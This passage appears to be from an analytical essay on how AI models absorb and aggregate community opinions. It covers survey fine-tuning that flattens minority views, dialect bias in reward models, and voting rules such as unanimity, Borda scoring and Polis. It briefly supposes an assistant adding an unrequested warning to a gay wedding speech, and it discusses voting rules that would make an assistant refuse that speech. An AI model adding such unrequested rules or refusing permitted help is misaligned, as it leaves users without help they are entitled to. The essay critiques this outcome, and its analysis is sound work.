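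OpenAI could reply that the UAE has alternatives. According to Albergotti, the country has tried for years to develop its own models that are proficient in Arabic and reflect its culture and values. A government that builds its own assistant can ignore OpenAI's red lines, so a restricted version of ChatGPT may be better for minorities than a national assistant with no outside limits. But Albergotti also says that only the United States and China can produce the most advanced models. The UAE wants a model it can't easily build, which gives OpenAI some power to insist on conditions.

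Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run small open models on a phone and adapt them to criticise their rulers. That may help an activist with technical skills, but it is unlikely to help the builder, whose problem is the software that somebody else uses.

### The Model Spec since February

OpenAI replaced the Model Spec with a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now centres on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reports that the red-line principles have not changed, so the division between consumer products and other deployments still stands.

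Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company added a default on following relevant social norms. This may make a model more deferential even where nobody has localised it. The 2025 version's rule on moral questions had the model describe such norms. The effect of the change depends on what "relevant" covers. If it means good manners and professional practice, the addition is harmless. But a model might also count the wedding guests' disapproval in Durban as a relevant norm, and add a warning to the speech that the groom's sister never asked for. Her request should prevail, because OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the new Spec. Examples could make this clear to the model, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

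Other leading developers now publish similar documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models differs from OpenAI's approach by emphasising character and virtue more than rules.

The difference could matter when a government runs its own deployment, because OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts does not bind that government. A model that follows the rules exactly may then give the civil servant only one side of the argument, while a model with a fair-minded character might mention the other side anyway. But outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has broken a specific promise, and would find it much harder to show that its model's character had changed to suit a customer.

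## Experiments in training models on a community's opinions

A developer who wants a model to follow a community's opinions has to learn them from data, because a community can't tell a company what positions its chatbot should take, as a government can. Researchers have trained models on survey answers, on the posts that online communities leave up, and on people's ratings of replies. The results suggest that a model can come closer to a community on average while representing fewer of the people in it.

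### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as trust, religion and politics. The training data came from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia, China and the United States. The researchers trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian answers to see how much those mainstream cultures mattered.

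Each test gave the model a description of a real respondent whose answers it had not seen, listing the person's country, region, sex, age, education, social class and marital status. The model then had to answer 31 survey questions as that person. This was done for 80 people per country.

They scored the results with a measure of how similar two answers, a and b, are. If a question's n possible answers form a scale, the similarity is

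S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1).

On a four-point scale, neighbouring answers score 0.67 and opposite ends score 0. On other questions, identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0. Two measures, both multiplied by 100, follow from this:

- **Alignment** is the average of S(model's answer for a person, that person's real answer).
- **Diversity** is the average of 1 − S(model's answer for one person, model's answer for a person from another country).

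Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in all twelve fine-tuned versions, compared with 37.9 for real people. One version of Google's Gemma-2 scored 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whichever country it was supposed to represent.

This is an odd outcome for training meant to teach cultural differences. A developer could avoid part of the problem by training a separate model for each country, which Zhang and colleagues did not try. Each model might still give everyone in its country the same answer.

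### How often the models chose the majority's answer

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a *majority choice rate*, the share of a model's answers that match the most common human answer, and a *choice pool size*, the number of different options the model chooses per question.

| Model | Majority choice rate (%): before | After, all 14 countries | After, without US and Australia | Choice pool size: before | After, all 14 countries | After, without US and Australia |
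|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3 | 38.5 | 52.3 | 45.8 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Mistral | 40.2 | 54.8 | 51.5 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 50.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3 | 40.8 | 57.7 | 51.5 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| **People** | **50.0** | | | **3.61** | | |

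Nine of the twelve fine-tuned versions chose the majority's answer more often than people do, though the paper says this of the fine-tuned models in general. Both versions of Gemma-2 fell below the human rate of 49.98%, as did the version of Qwen3 trained without data from the United States and Australia. The shrinking range of answers is much stronger evidence of flattening. Gemma-2 settled on roughly one answer per question, and often it wasn't the most common one.

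When asked about trusting people of another nationality, most people (53.8%) answered "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for every person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had defaulted to a cautious answer close to most people's views. But "Trust somewhat" would have earned a higher average similarity score, because more than half of the people had chosen it. Whatever the cause, training on a community's opinions had produced models that expressed more prejudice against foreigners than most of the people they were imitating.

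Alignment also fell for some minority groups. For the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The paper describes this as damage across all the model families, but its figures are mixed. After fine-tuning on the full training data, three models matched the group better and three matched it worse, one of them only slightly. Without the American and Australian answers, all six matched it worse than before fine-tuning, even though Nigerians then made up a larger share of the data. The paper says only that these Nigerians had certain social and economic characteristics, and choosing a group because models match it badly can exaggerate the damage.

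### Why it pays to give the commonest answer

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents disapprove of same-sex marriage and 40 approve, and a model can't predict a resident's view from their age, sex or education. If it answers "disapprove" for everyone, it gets 60 people right. If it answers at random, with "disapprove" 60% of the time and "approve" 40% of the time, it gets 52 right on average, 36 of the 60 who disapprove and 16 of the 40 who approve. The random answers reproduce the town's 60/40 split but get a lower score.

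For any majority short of unanimity, a model that always gives the majority view is right more often than one that answers in proportion to people's views. If a share p of people hold the majority view, the first model is right p of the time and the second only p² + (1 − p)² of the time. A developer who picks the model with the most correct individual answers is therefore likely to pick one that ignores the minority.

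Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this on World Values Survey questions in twelve countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most accurate model, which Ziaei fine-tuned on the survey, was right 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the spread of people's, measured by standard deviation. For Nigeria, its answers had 11% of the spread of people's, compared with 70–87% for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The problem isn't confined to very small models, since this one has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 4 to 9 billion for the models that Zhang and colleagues used.

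Ziaei also tried rewarding a small Qwen model for each answer according to how common that answer was among people in the same country. Ziaei intended this to reproduce the spread of opinion, but the most common answer always received the largest reward. The spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%.

Part of the flattening that Zhang and colleagues found could come from how they collected the answers. They always took a model's single most likely answer, so a model that had learned the town's 60–40 split perfectly would still output "disapprove" every time. Ziaei tested this explanation by sampling answers from two fine-tuned models according to each model's own probabilities. In the most accurate one, the spread rose only from 50% to 51% of the human figure. Ziaei had trained these models by a different method, so the test doesn't rule out the explanation for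 the earlier results, but it makes it less likely to account for all of the flattening.

Flattening does not always hurt a vulnerable group. On the survey question of whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, Ziaei's most accurate model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o gave equally uniform answers. Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The models were wrong about Kenyan opinion, but their answer would be much safer for a Kenyan woman asking for advice than her country's average.

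### Opinion within a country's minorities

Models also exaggerate agreement within smaller groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' answers with a 2020 election survey of Americans and found that the models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within each subgroup. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in both American and Chinese data, that models tended to give everyone in a demographic group the same opinion.

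According to *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), asking a model what percentage of a group would give each answer generally works better than asking it to play the group's members one by one. But when asked for percentages, the models instead overestimated how much members of political groups, especially liberals, disagreed with one another.

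Correcting a model for one badly served group can shift the error to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning a Polish model, Bielik, on the five groups it had represented worst, out of 63 defined by country, sex, age and education. The training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The model's overall error fell by 16.8%, and it improved on all five groups. But the worst-served groups, previously elderly Americans, were now elderly Chinese people. A developer who checked only the groups being corrected would have missed this change.

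Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues included ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation in its descriptions of people, so their results can't show how well the models would represent a gay Nigerian or a member of a religious minority in Jordan.

The experiments also test only whether a model can choose a number on a survey scale while playing a character. This is very different from advising a real person, and a model might do one badly and the other well. Twelve or fourteen countries is a small sample too. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) projects that scale alone could greatly reduce errors in estimating opinion. But general ability predicted accuracy much better for Canada than for Pakistan or Myanmar, so people in those two countries have less reason to expect the next model to estimate their opinions more accurately.

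### Learning from what a community leaves standing

Most online communities have never had a survey of their values. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning their norms from the posts that members accept. The method has four steps:

1. Collect posts that the community has left up, replied to or upvoted. Software converts each one into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together, like points on a map.
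2. For a new conversation, find the most similar earlier conversations (150 in the main experiments) and the replies that people posted in them.
3. Score each possible new reply by how closely the earlier replies cluster around it. The score is based on the average of K(x, xⱼ), where x is the new reply, xⱼ is an earlier one, and K shrinks as the two become less similar.
4. Treat the higher-scoring reply as the one the community prefers, and fine-tune the model on these pairs as if people had rated them.

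Gerard and Volkova first tested the scores on seven Reddit forums where they knew which replies had won more votes. The scores picked the more popular reply in 57–72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 65–80% for a model trained on people's actual preferences. The method did almost as well as that model on a history forum but far worse on a cooking forum. It generally worked better the more strongly voters agreed. It is therefore least reliable when a community is divided, when a minority has the most at stake.

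They then trained a small model to write replies for eating-disorder support groups on several platforms and for Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. Three AI judges preferred its replies to the original model's in 72–81% of comparisons, but to those of a model fine-tuned on the same posts in the ordinary way in only 54–58%. The judges assessed whether a reply was relevant and sounded authentic, not whether it would help someone with an eating disorder.

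Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces harmful and exclusionary norms. It learns from "those who remain" and ignores silent readers and people who have left. Suppose the members of a football forum often joke about gay players, and most gay fans eventually leave. The jokes remain and few people are left to object, so a new joke about gay players would score well and a complaint about it would score badly. Many of the remaining members may dislike the jokes and scroll past them, but the method records only common practice, so it misses their disapproval. The most active posters stand in for everyone else, much as organised complainants did at the FCC.

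People could also manipulate the scores by coordinating their votes. For these reasons, Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform and say that any correction of bad norms has to come from outside the data.

### Ratings and African American Language

A developer who pays people to rate replies can at least choose the raters, but the raters' prejudices, or gaps in what they rate, can still affect the model. Many developers use the ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. They then use its scores to train the assistant.

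In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream English. All 17 models were worse at identifying the better reply after translation. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

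In one example, someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the reply "1234" when the exchange was translated into African American Language. In another, someone asked where to have a sick dog put down. A different model preferred a sympathetic reply when the replies were in mainstream English, but a flat refusal to help when they were in African American Language.

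The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot using standard English as more trustworthy than one using their dialect. But nobody had asked the users which they preferred, and the decision should be theirs.

The main weakness of the study is the translation software. Speakers of the dialect who checked its rules found that it preserved meaning well but that its output sounded only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, the bias was no longer consistent. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American one higher, and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so they were not a good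 test of a reward model either. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a follow-up, also found unstable preferences. Reward models gave higher scores to words found only in the dialect when the words appeared in isolation, but often penalised the dialect in longer passages, depending on the task and the model.

The cause may be disregard more than hostility. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data used to train reward models, so the models had few chances to learn what its speakers prefer. But raters' attitudes matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. In an earlier experiment, telling raters which dialect a tweet was probably in made them less likely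 to label it offensive. Anyone who collects ratings could take this precaution with little effort.

Replacing the raters with AI wouldn't remove the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional than equivalent texts in standard English.

### Methods that keep minority views

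The most direct remedy is to train and score a model on the whole spread of answers instead of on individual ones. If a town is split 60–40 on a question, a model that predicts 60–40 then scores better than one that predicts 100–0. According to *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), this works well on questions from the survey used in training but less well on other questions.

Other methods need no survey of the community. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide a country into groups by age, sex and other relevant characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity. They prompt a model for several viewpoints within each group, estimate how a person with each viewpoint would answer, and average the results. Across 131 countries, this reduced error by 8–26% compared with an earlier method that gave each broad community a single set of views. Counting every group equally worked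 slightly better than weighting groups by population, though other ways of weighing opinions could treat minorities very differently. But the viewpoints come from the model, so if the model has learned only a stereotype of some group, several viewpoints may just repeat it.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes people by their values, taken from real survey responses, instead of by their age or class. After adjustment, the spread of simulated answers closely matched the spread among real people. Ziaei had less success with a simpler fix. Sending 5% of questions to a different model without the survey training raised the spread for Nigeria from 13% of the human figure to 36%.

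Developers who rely on ratings need to give people clearly different replies to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. As in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, a model learns little about values from ratings of such similar replies. Prompting a model to vary its replies deliberately made it much easier to learn what different people wanted.

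These methods improve estimates of what people think, but an assistant still has to decide what to do with them. If it answered South Africans in proportion to national opinion, it would turn down about six in ten people who asked for help with a speech for a gay wedding, and whether the woman in Durban got help would depend on chance.

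## Rules for combining individual judgments, and what each does to a minority

A developer who knew exactly what every resident found acceptable would still need an *aggregation rule*, a method for turning those opinions into one standard. Majority voting is the most familiar one. The choice of rule can determine whether an assistant helps a minority, even if nobody's opinion changes.

Courts don't give obscenity jurors one, so the economist Alan Miller tried to work out mathematically which rules would be fair.

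### Miller's four conditions

*Community Standards* (Miller, 2013) models a community of n people who judge every book, film and picture that anyone has made or could make. Each person has a standard that sorts these works into obscene and acceptable, and an aggregation rule combines the n individual standards into one for the community. Any standard, individual or communal, can class whichever works it likes as obscene, but not all of them. The model uses only people's private views, so it excludes mistaken guesses about what their neighbours think.

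Miller proposed four conditions, or axioms, that a fair rule should satisfy:

- Homogeneity: if everyone has the same standard, it becomes the community's standard.
- Responsiveness: if people's standards change and nobody becomes less tolerant, the community's standard must not become less tolerant either.
- Anonymity: everyone counts equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap standards.
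- Neutrality: the rule treats all works alike. If everyone swaps their judgments of *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the community's judgments of those books must swap too.

Miller proves in *The Problem of Obscenity*, a later article for lawyers, that only the unanimity rule satisfies all these modest-sounding conditions. Under this rule, the community bans a work only if every member would ban it. The 2013 version of the theorem is slightly weaker because it assumes a finite number of works. Other rules can then satisfy the conditions too, but they give the same result as unanimity once each person accepts at least n works.

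Under the unanimity rule, a bookseller who lived in the district could prevent a conviction by finding the book acceptable. Courts clearly mean something else by community standards, so Miller concludes that the standards they describe "do not and cannot exist".

### Why majority rule fails

Suppose a third of all works are left-wing, a third centrist and a third right-wing. Ann accepts only the left-wing works, Ben only the centrist ones and Carla only the right-wing ones. Each work has one supporter and two opponents, so majority rule bans everything, although none of the three wanted that. If a ban requires unanimity, the community permits everything.

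An obvious repair is to follow the majority unless that would ban everything, and in that case to ban only what everyone would ban. At first this permits all the works. Now suppose Ann comes to accept centrist works as well. Centrist works then have a majority, so the exception no longer applies and the community bans everything else. A seller of right-wing books could go to prison because Ann became more tolerant, which violates responsiveness.

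Other fixes violate other axioms. A rule that always permits the Bible violates neutrality, and one that lets the president permit any work violates anonymity. A rule that never bans anything violates homogeneity, because it can fail to adopt a standard that everyone shares.

The proof that only unanimity works has two steps.

1. *The community must ban any work that everyone would ban.* Imagine that all members become more tolerant, so that each accepts whatever anyone accepted before. They now have identical standards, and by homogeneity the community bans exactly what they all ban. Since nobody became less tolerant, responsiveness means that the community must have banned those works before the change too.
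2. *The community must permit any work that at least one person accepts.* Suppose Ann accepts a particular novel. Imagine that everyone becomes stricter, until each person accepts only a small set of works. The sets are the same size and don't overlap, and Ann's still includes the novel. By the first step, the community bans everything outside these sets, so it must permit something inside them. Only the names of the people and the works distinguish one set from another, so anonymity and neutrality require the community to permit them all. When everyone returns to their original, more tolerant standard, responsiveness keeps the novel legal.

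### What a defender of majority rule could give up

The theorem depends on the requirement that the community permit something. Without it, majority rule satisfies all four axioms. A defender of majority rule could argue that the requirement is unnecessary because American law already protects works of serious value and works without explicit sex, so a majority that banned everything else would still permit most literature. Miller replies that people's standards cover all works, and that "obscene" means much worse than average, which can't be true of everything. This reply is not entirely convincing, because a court or an AI developer that already protects some works may not mind if the majority bans all the others.

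The other option is to give up full neutrality. Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, considers works that have a natural order, such as from left to right. Each person accepts a continuous stretch of the line, and the community permits the works between the median left-hand limit and the median right-hand limit. In the example, it permits Ben's centrist works and bans the rest. This *median rule* is coherent and follows the majority in setting each limit, but it permits none of the works Ann or Carla wanted.

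Sexual material might have such an order. Proctor's proposed survey relied on one, asking residents to rank examples from mild to extreme. If the scale measured only how explicit a picture was, two men kissing would be at the same point as a man and a woman kissing, and no resident could ban one without the other. But if residents ranked the kiss between two men as more extreme, the scale would contain their prejudice before anyone had set a limit.

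The unanimity rule protects a minority well against bans. A single person who accepted gay wedding speeches, such as the woman in Durban, could stop a community from forbidding them. But the rule doesn't protect her from abuse. If one resident finds jokes about beating up gay men acceptable, the community can't ban those either, however many people they frighten.

### Averaging people's preferences

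Developers who train an assistant on ratings may not think of themselves as holding a vote, but they are combining judgments too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on the rules hidden in this training. Under idealised conditions, the standard way of training a reward model ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting method. A reply y gets the score

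score(y) = average, over the other replies z, of the share of people who prefer y to z.

With only two replies, the more popular one wins, but adding a third that hardly anyone wants can change the result. Suppose each reply's score is its average share of the vote against the others. 60% of raters most want an assistant to refuse to write a speech for a gay wedding, and prefer a good speech to a clumsy one. The other 40% prefer the good speech, then the clumsy one, then a refusal. The refusal beats each speech by 60 to 40, so it scores 0.6. The good speech gets 40% against the refusal and 100% against the clumsy speech, so it scores 0.7 and wins. Without the clumsy speech, the refusal would have won. If the developer had included a rude refusal instead of the clumsy speech, the polite refusal would have gained in the same way.

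Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which amounts to counting how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. The refusal wins both of its contests, so the minority loses under that method even with the clumsy speech included.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose the 60% would rate the refusal 6 out of 10 and the good speech 5, while the 40% would rate them 0 and 10. The speech then averages 7 and the refusal 3.6, but a comparison of the two shows only that 60% prefer the refusal. Averaging ratings can therefore help a minority that cares more than the majority does. It can equally help a prejudiced minority with strong feelings, or anyone who exaggerates. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish people who barely care from people who are bitterly divided, but that two can be enough under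 certain assumptions.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the reward model and looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote. It has the best possible guarantee for average satisfaction when each person makes one comparison. But if one reply beats every other by majority vote, the method always chooses it, so a 40% minority would get the refusal every time.

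### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed judging a model by the group it serves worst. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a separate reward model for each group, and then trains the assistant repeatedly, each time to please whichever group currently gives it the lowest score. If F(u, π) is group u's average score for model π, the aim is to choose

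the π that maximises the smallest F(u, π) across all groups,

with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The first test used GPT-2, a small, old model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, ignoring the minority's preference. The new method produced reviews that were positive and short.

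In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on both groups and varied the size of the majority.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

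Once one group was twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

The researchers then compared the assistants' answers with those of the original model. On the same pair of groups, an assistant trained the ordinary way on the 10:1 data won 55% of comparisons when judged by the majority's preferences and 45% when judged by the minority's. The assistant trained to help the worst-off group won 57.5% by the majority's preferences and 60% by the minority's. It is encouraging that the majority did no worse, but each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was both the simulated user and the judge. The film reviews were also an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, whereas an assistant can't satisfy both people who want it to discuss same-sex couples and people who want it to refuse.

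### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform for finding points of agreement among large numbers of people. Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.
2. Software places the participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into between two and five groups.
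3. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (1 + A) / (2 + N), where N is the number of votes from the group and A is the number of "agree" votes.
4. It multiplies the groups' estimates together.

*Group-aware* or *group-informed consensus* gives a statement a high score only if every group tends to agree with it. If 90% of one group and 10% of another agree, the score is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), whereas 50% support in both gives 0.25. The size of the groups doesn't affect the score, which Small and colleagues say helps protect against the tyranny of the majority.

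The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used this score to choose principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes on how a chatbot should behave. They also submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicate, irrelevant, unintelligible or hateful ones.

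Polis found two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers kept the statements that scored at least 0.723 and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles that a model is trained to follow. At that cut-off, a statement with 85% support in both groups just about qualified. A statement that everyone in the larger group supported still needed support from about 72% of the smaller group. A bare majority therefore could not have put anything into this constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 law paper, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority".

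Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The same cut-off would have been much stricter if Polis had found more groups. With five groups, a statement would have needed about 94% support in each.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two did equally well in tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was especially large for disability. The public had asked for answers that suited disabled people, a request that Anthropic's constitution did not specifically include.

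This doesn't show that multiplying the groups' support reduced the bias. Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on the statements with the most votes overall, and since the participants mostly agreed with one another, those statements might have been similar to the ones chosen by multiplying. The moderators had also removed hateful statements, so they could not enter the constitution however many people supported them. The researchers also did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested whether models trained this way obey each principle in their constitution.

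### Reserving places for minorities

A constitution has room for many principles, so a developer can reserve some for minorities instead of requiring everyone to agree on all of them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of choosing a few statements to represent what Americans had said about the right to protest. One of the rules is proportional. If the final list has k places and at least 1/k of the participants agree on some statement, at least one of those participants must approve of something on the list.

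On two divisive questions, choosing the statements with the most approvals left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing statements at random. Ranking statements by their support in the least supportive political group did better, and proportional rules usually did better still when the list was short. The results were similar for a British citizens' assembly. But a proportional rule can't divide a single decision, such as whether an assistant answers a question about a same-sex couple.

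*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies fairness rules earlier, when a developer decides whose feedback to collect. This might have helped the smaller group in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, because the reward model predicted that group's choices less accurately as the group's share of the data shrank.

### One vote under several rules

Suppose a community votes on whether an assistant should refuse to discuss same-sex couples. A majority group makes up 80% of the community, and 65% of its members want the assistant to refuse. A minority group makes up the other 20%, and only 5% of its members want that.

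| Rule | Refuse | Discuss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 5% = 53% | 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 95% = 47% | Refuse |
| Worst-off group's support | 5% | 35% | Discuss |
| Product of the groups' support | 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 | 0.35 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33 | Discuss |
| Unanimity needed for a ban | 53% | Not needed | Discuss |

Under a majority vote, the minority's near-total opposition isn't quite enough to change the result. Under the product rule, discussion wins by about ten to one, because the majority is divided while the minority is nearly unanimous. Discussion also wins under the worst-off rule, but by a narrower margin.

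### Who counts as a group

The minority wins under the product and worst-off rules only if someone has identified it as a group. Suppose the developer instead divides the same voters, with the same opinions, into north and south, and 53% of each half wants the assistant to refuse. Refusal then wins under both rules, with a product of 0.28 against 0.22 for discussing.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) leaves open how best to define the groups. A developer could ask people about their sexual orientation, but in a country that prosecutes gay people, honest answers could endanger them. Polis avoids such questions by grouping people by their votes. But it never finds more than five groups, so a small minority can disappear inside a larger one. Suppose gay people make up 5% of a Polis group, all of them oppose a statement, and 60% of the other members support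 it. Their opposition lowers the group's support only from 60% to 57%.

On its map, Polis also treats a "pass" as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing, so people who pass on statements about homosexuality because they are afraid to answer will look neutral, whatever they think.

### A veto for prejudiced groups

The same rules can let a prejudiced minority impose its view on a community that mostly rejects it. Suppose now that a hostile group makes up a fifth of the community, and only 5% of it wants the assistant to discuss same-sex couples, compared with 90% of the larger group. Discussion wins a majority vote by 73 to 27, but the hostile group's view wins under the product rule, 0.095 to 0.045, and under the worst-off rule, 0.10 to 0.05.

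*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes the worst-off measure as "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment". The product rule is only slightly less vulnerable to this. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which is about distributing benefits, points out that one person with a score of zero reduces both measures to zero, however well everyone else does. The formula in Polis never produces exactly zero, but it comes very close when a large group unanimously disagrees.

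Miller's unanimity rule avoids this problem because one person can stop a ban but can't force one. A developer could adapt the rule by having the assistant refuse a topic only when there is wide agreement in every group that it should. With Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.723, refusal would fail in both versions of the vote, where it scores 0.03 and 0.095. The hostile group could no longer silence the assistant, and the developer could set the cut-off low enough that a few eccentrics would not block every restriction.

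But a rule against insults is also a restriction, so a group that enjoyed insulting gay people could block it. The developer would have to prohibit the insults regardless of the vote, much as Huang and colleagues removed hateful statements under criteria they had set in advance.

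## Limits on deference compared

A developer who bans insults against gay people, regardless of how the community votes, has set a minimum standard. Courts and companies have limited the influence of local opinion in other ways, and each limit protects something different.

| Limit | Example | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one question from local judgment | American juries may not use local taste to decide whether a work has serious value | Works whose worth somebody can explain, however few people like them | The defence has to find witnesses, and local opinion still decides what is offensive |
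| Requiring harm | Canadian prosecutors must prove harm to convict someone of indecency | Harmless conduct, including kinds that no legislator has thought of | Officials can call their disapproval "harm" if nobody insists on evidence |
| A fixed list of rights | The European Court's rulings on gay sex and speech; OpenAI's red-line principles | Whatever is on the list, even against a very large majority | Groups that the list leaves out, and governments that ignore it |
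| Personal settings | Facebook's plan for regional defaults | What members of a minority can see | Their chance of being seen by people who never change the default |
| Disclosure | ChatGPT's notices about legal omissions | The user's chance to look elsewhere | People affected by answers they never read |

If an assistant follows majority opinion in Durban and declines to write the wedding speech, a harm requirement would probably help the groom's sister most, because the developer would have to say whom the speech injures. The developer could also let the community settle the language and form of a speech but not who deserves one. A list of rights would help only if it covered equal service. OpenAI's red-line principles rule out "targeted or scaled exclusion", which may or may not include a polite refusal. She could turn off the refusal with a personal setting if she knew the setting existed.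 Disclosure would tell her why the assistant had refused but would not get her the speech.

A list is easier to check than a harm requirement, because anyone can see whether an assistant used a slur, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence of harm is good enough. But whoever writes the list has to foresee every group that will need its protection. A developer could use both, keeping a short list for foreseeable dangers and requiring evidence of harm whenever a local standard restricts anything else. Voting rules that give minorities extra weight protect them less securely than either, because the outcome still depends on a vote.

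All these limits assume that some popular opinions deserve less deference than others. British lawyers and philosophers argued about the reasons in the 1960s, when the opinion at issue was that gay men should be imprisoned.

### Devlin's jury and Hart's reply

In 1957 a government committee led by John Wolfenden recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that Britain stop punishing sex between consenting men in private, because it thought some private morality was not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, disagreed in a 1959 lecture. He argued that shared moral beliefs hold a society together just as its government does, so a society may use the law against immorality for the same reason it may punish treason. He reasoned that one man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but a country where half the population did so would be in trouble.

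Devlin proposed identifying a society's shared morality by asking what any twelve people, drawn at random, could be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion, rather than by counting heads. This is a demanding standard. If 59% of South Africans oppose same-sex marriage, the chance that twelve random South Africans would all oppose it before discussion is about 1 in 560. Even in Nigeria, where 2% support it, about a fifth of such groups would include at least one supporter. Discussion might persuade the dissenters or frighten them into silence.

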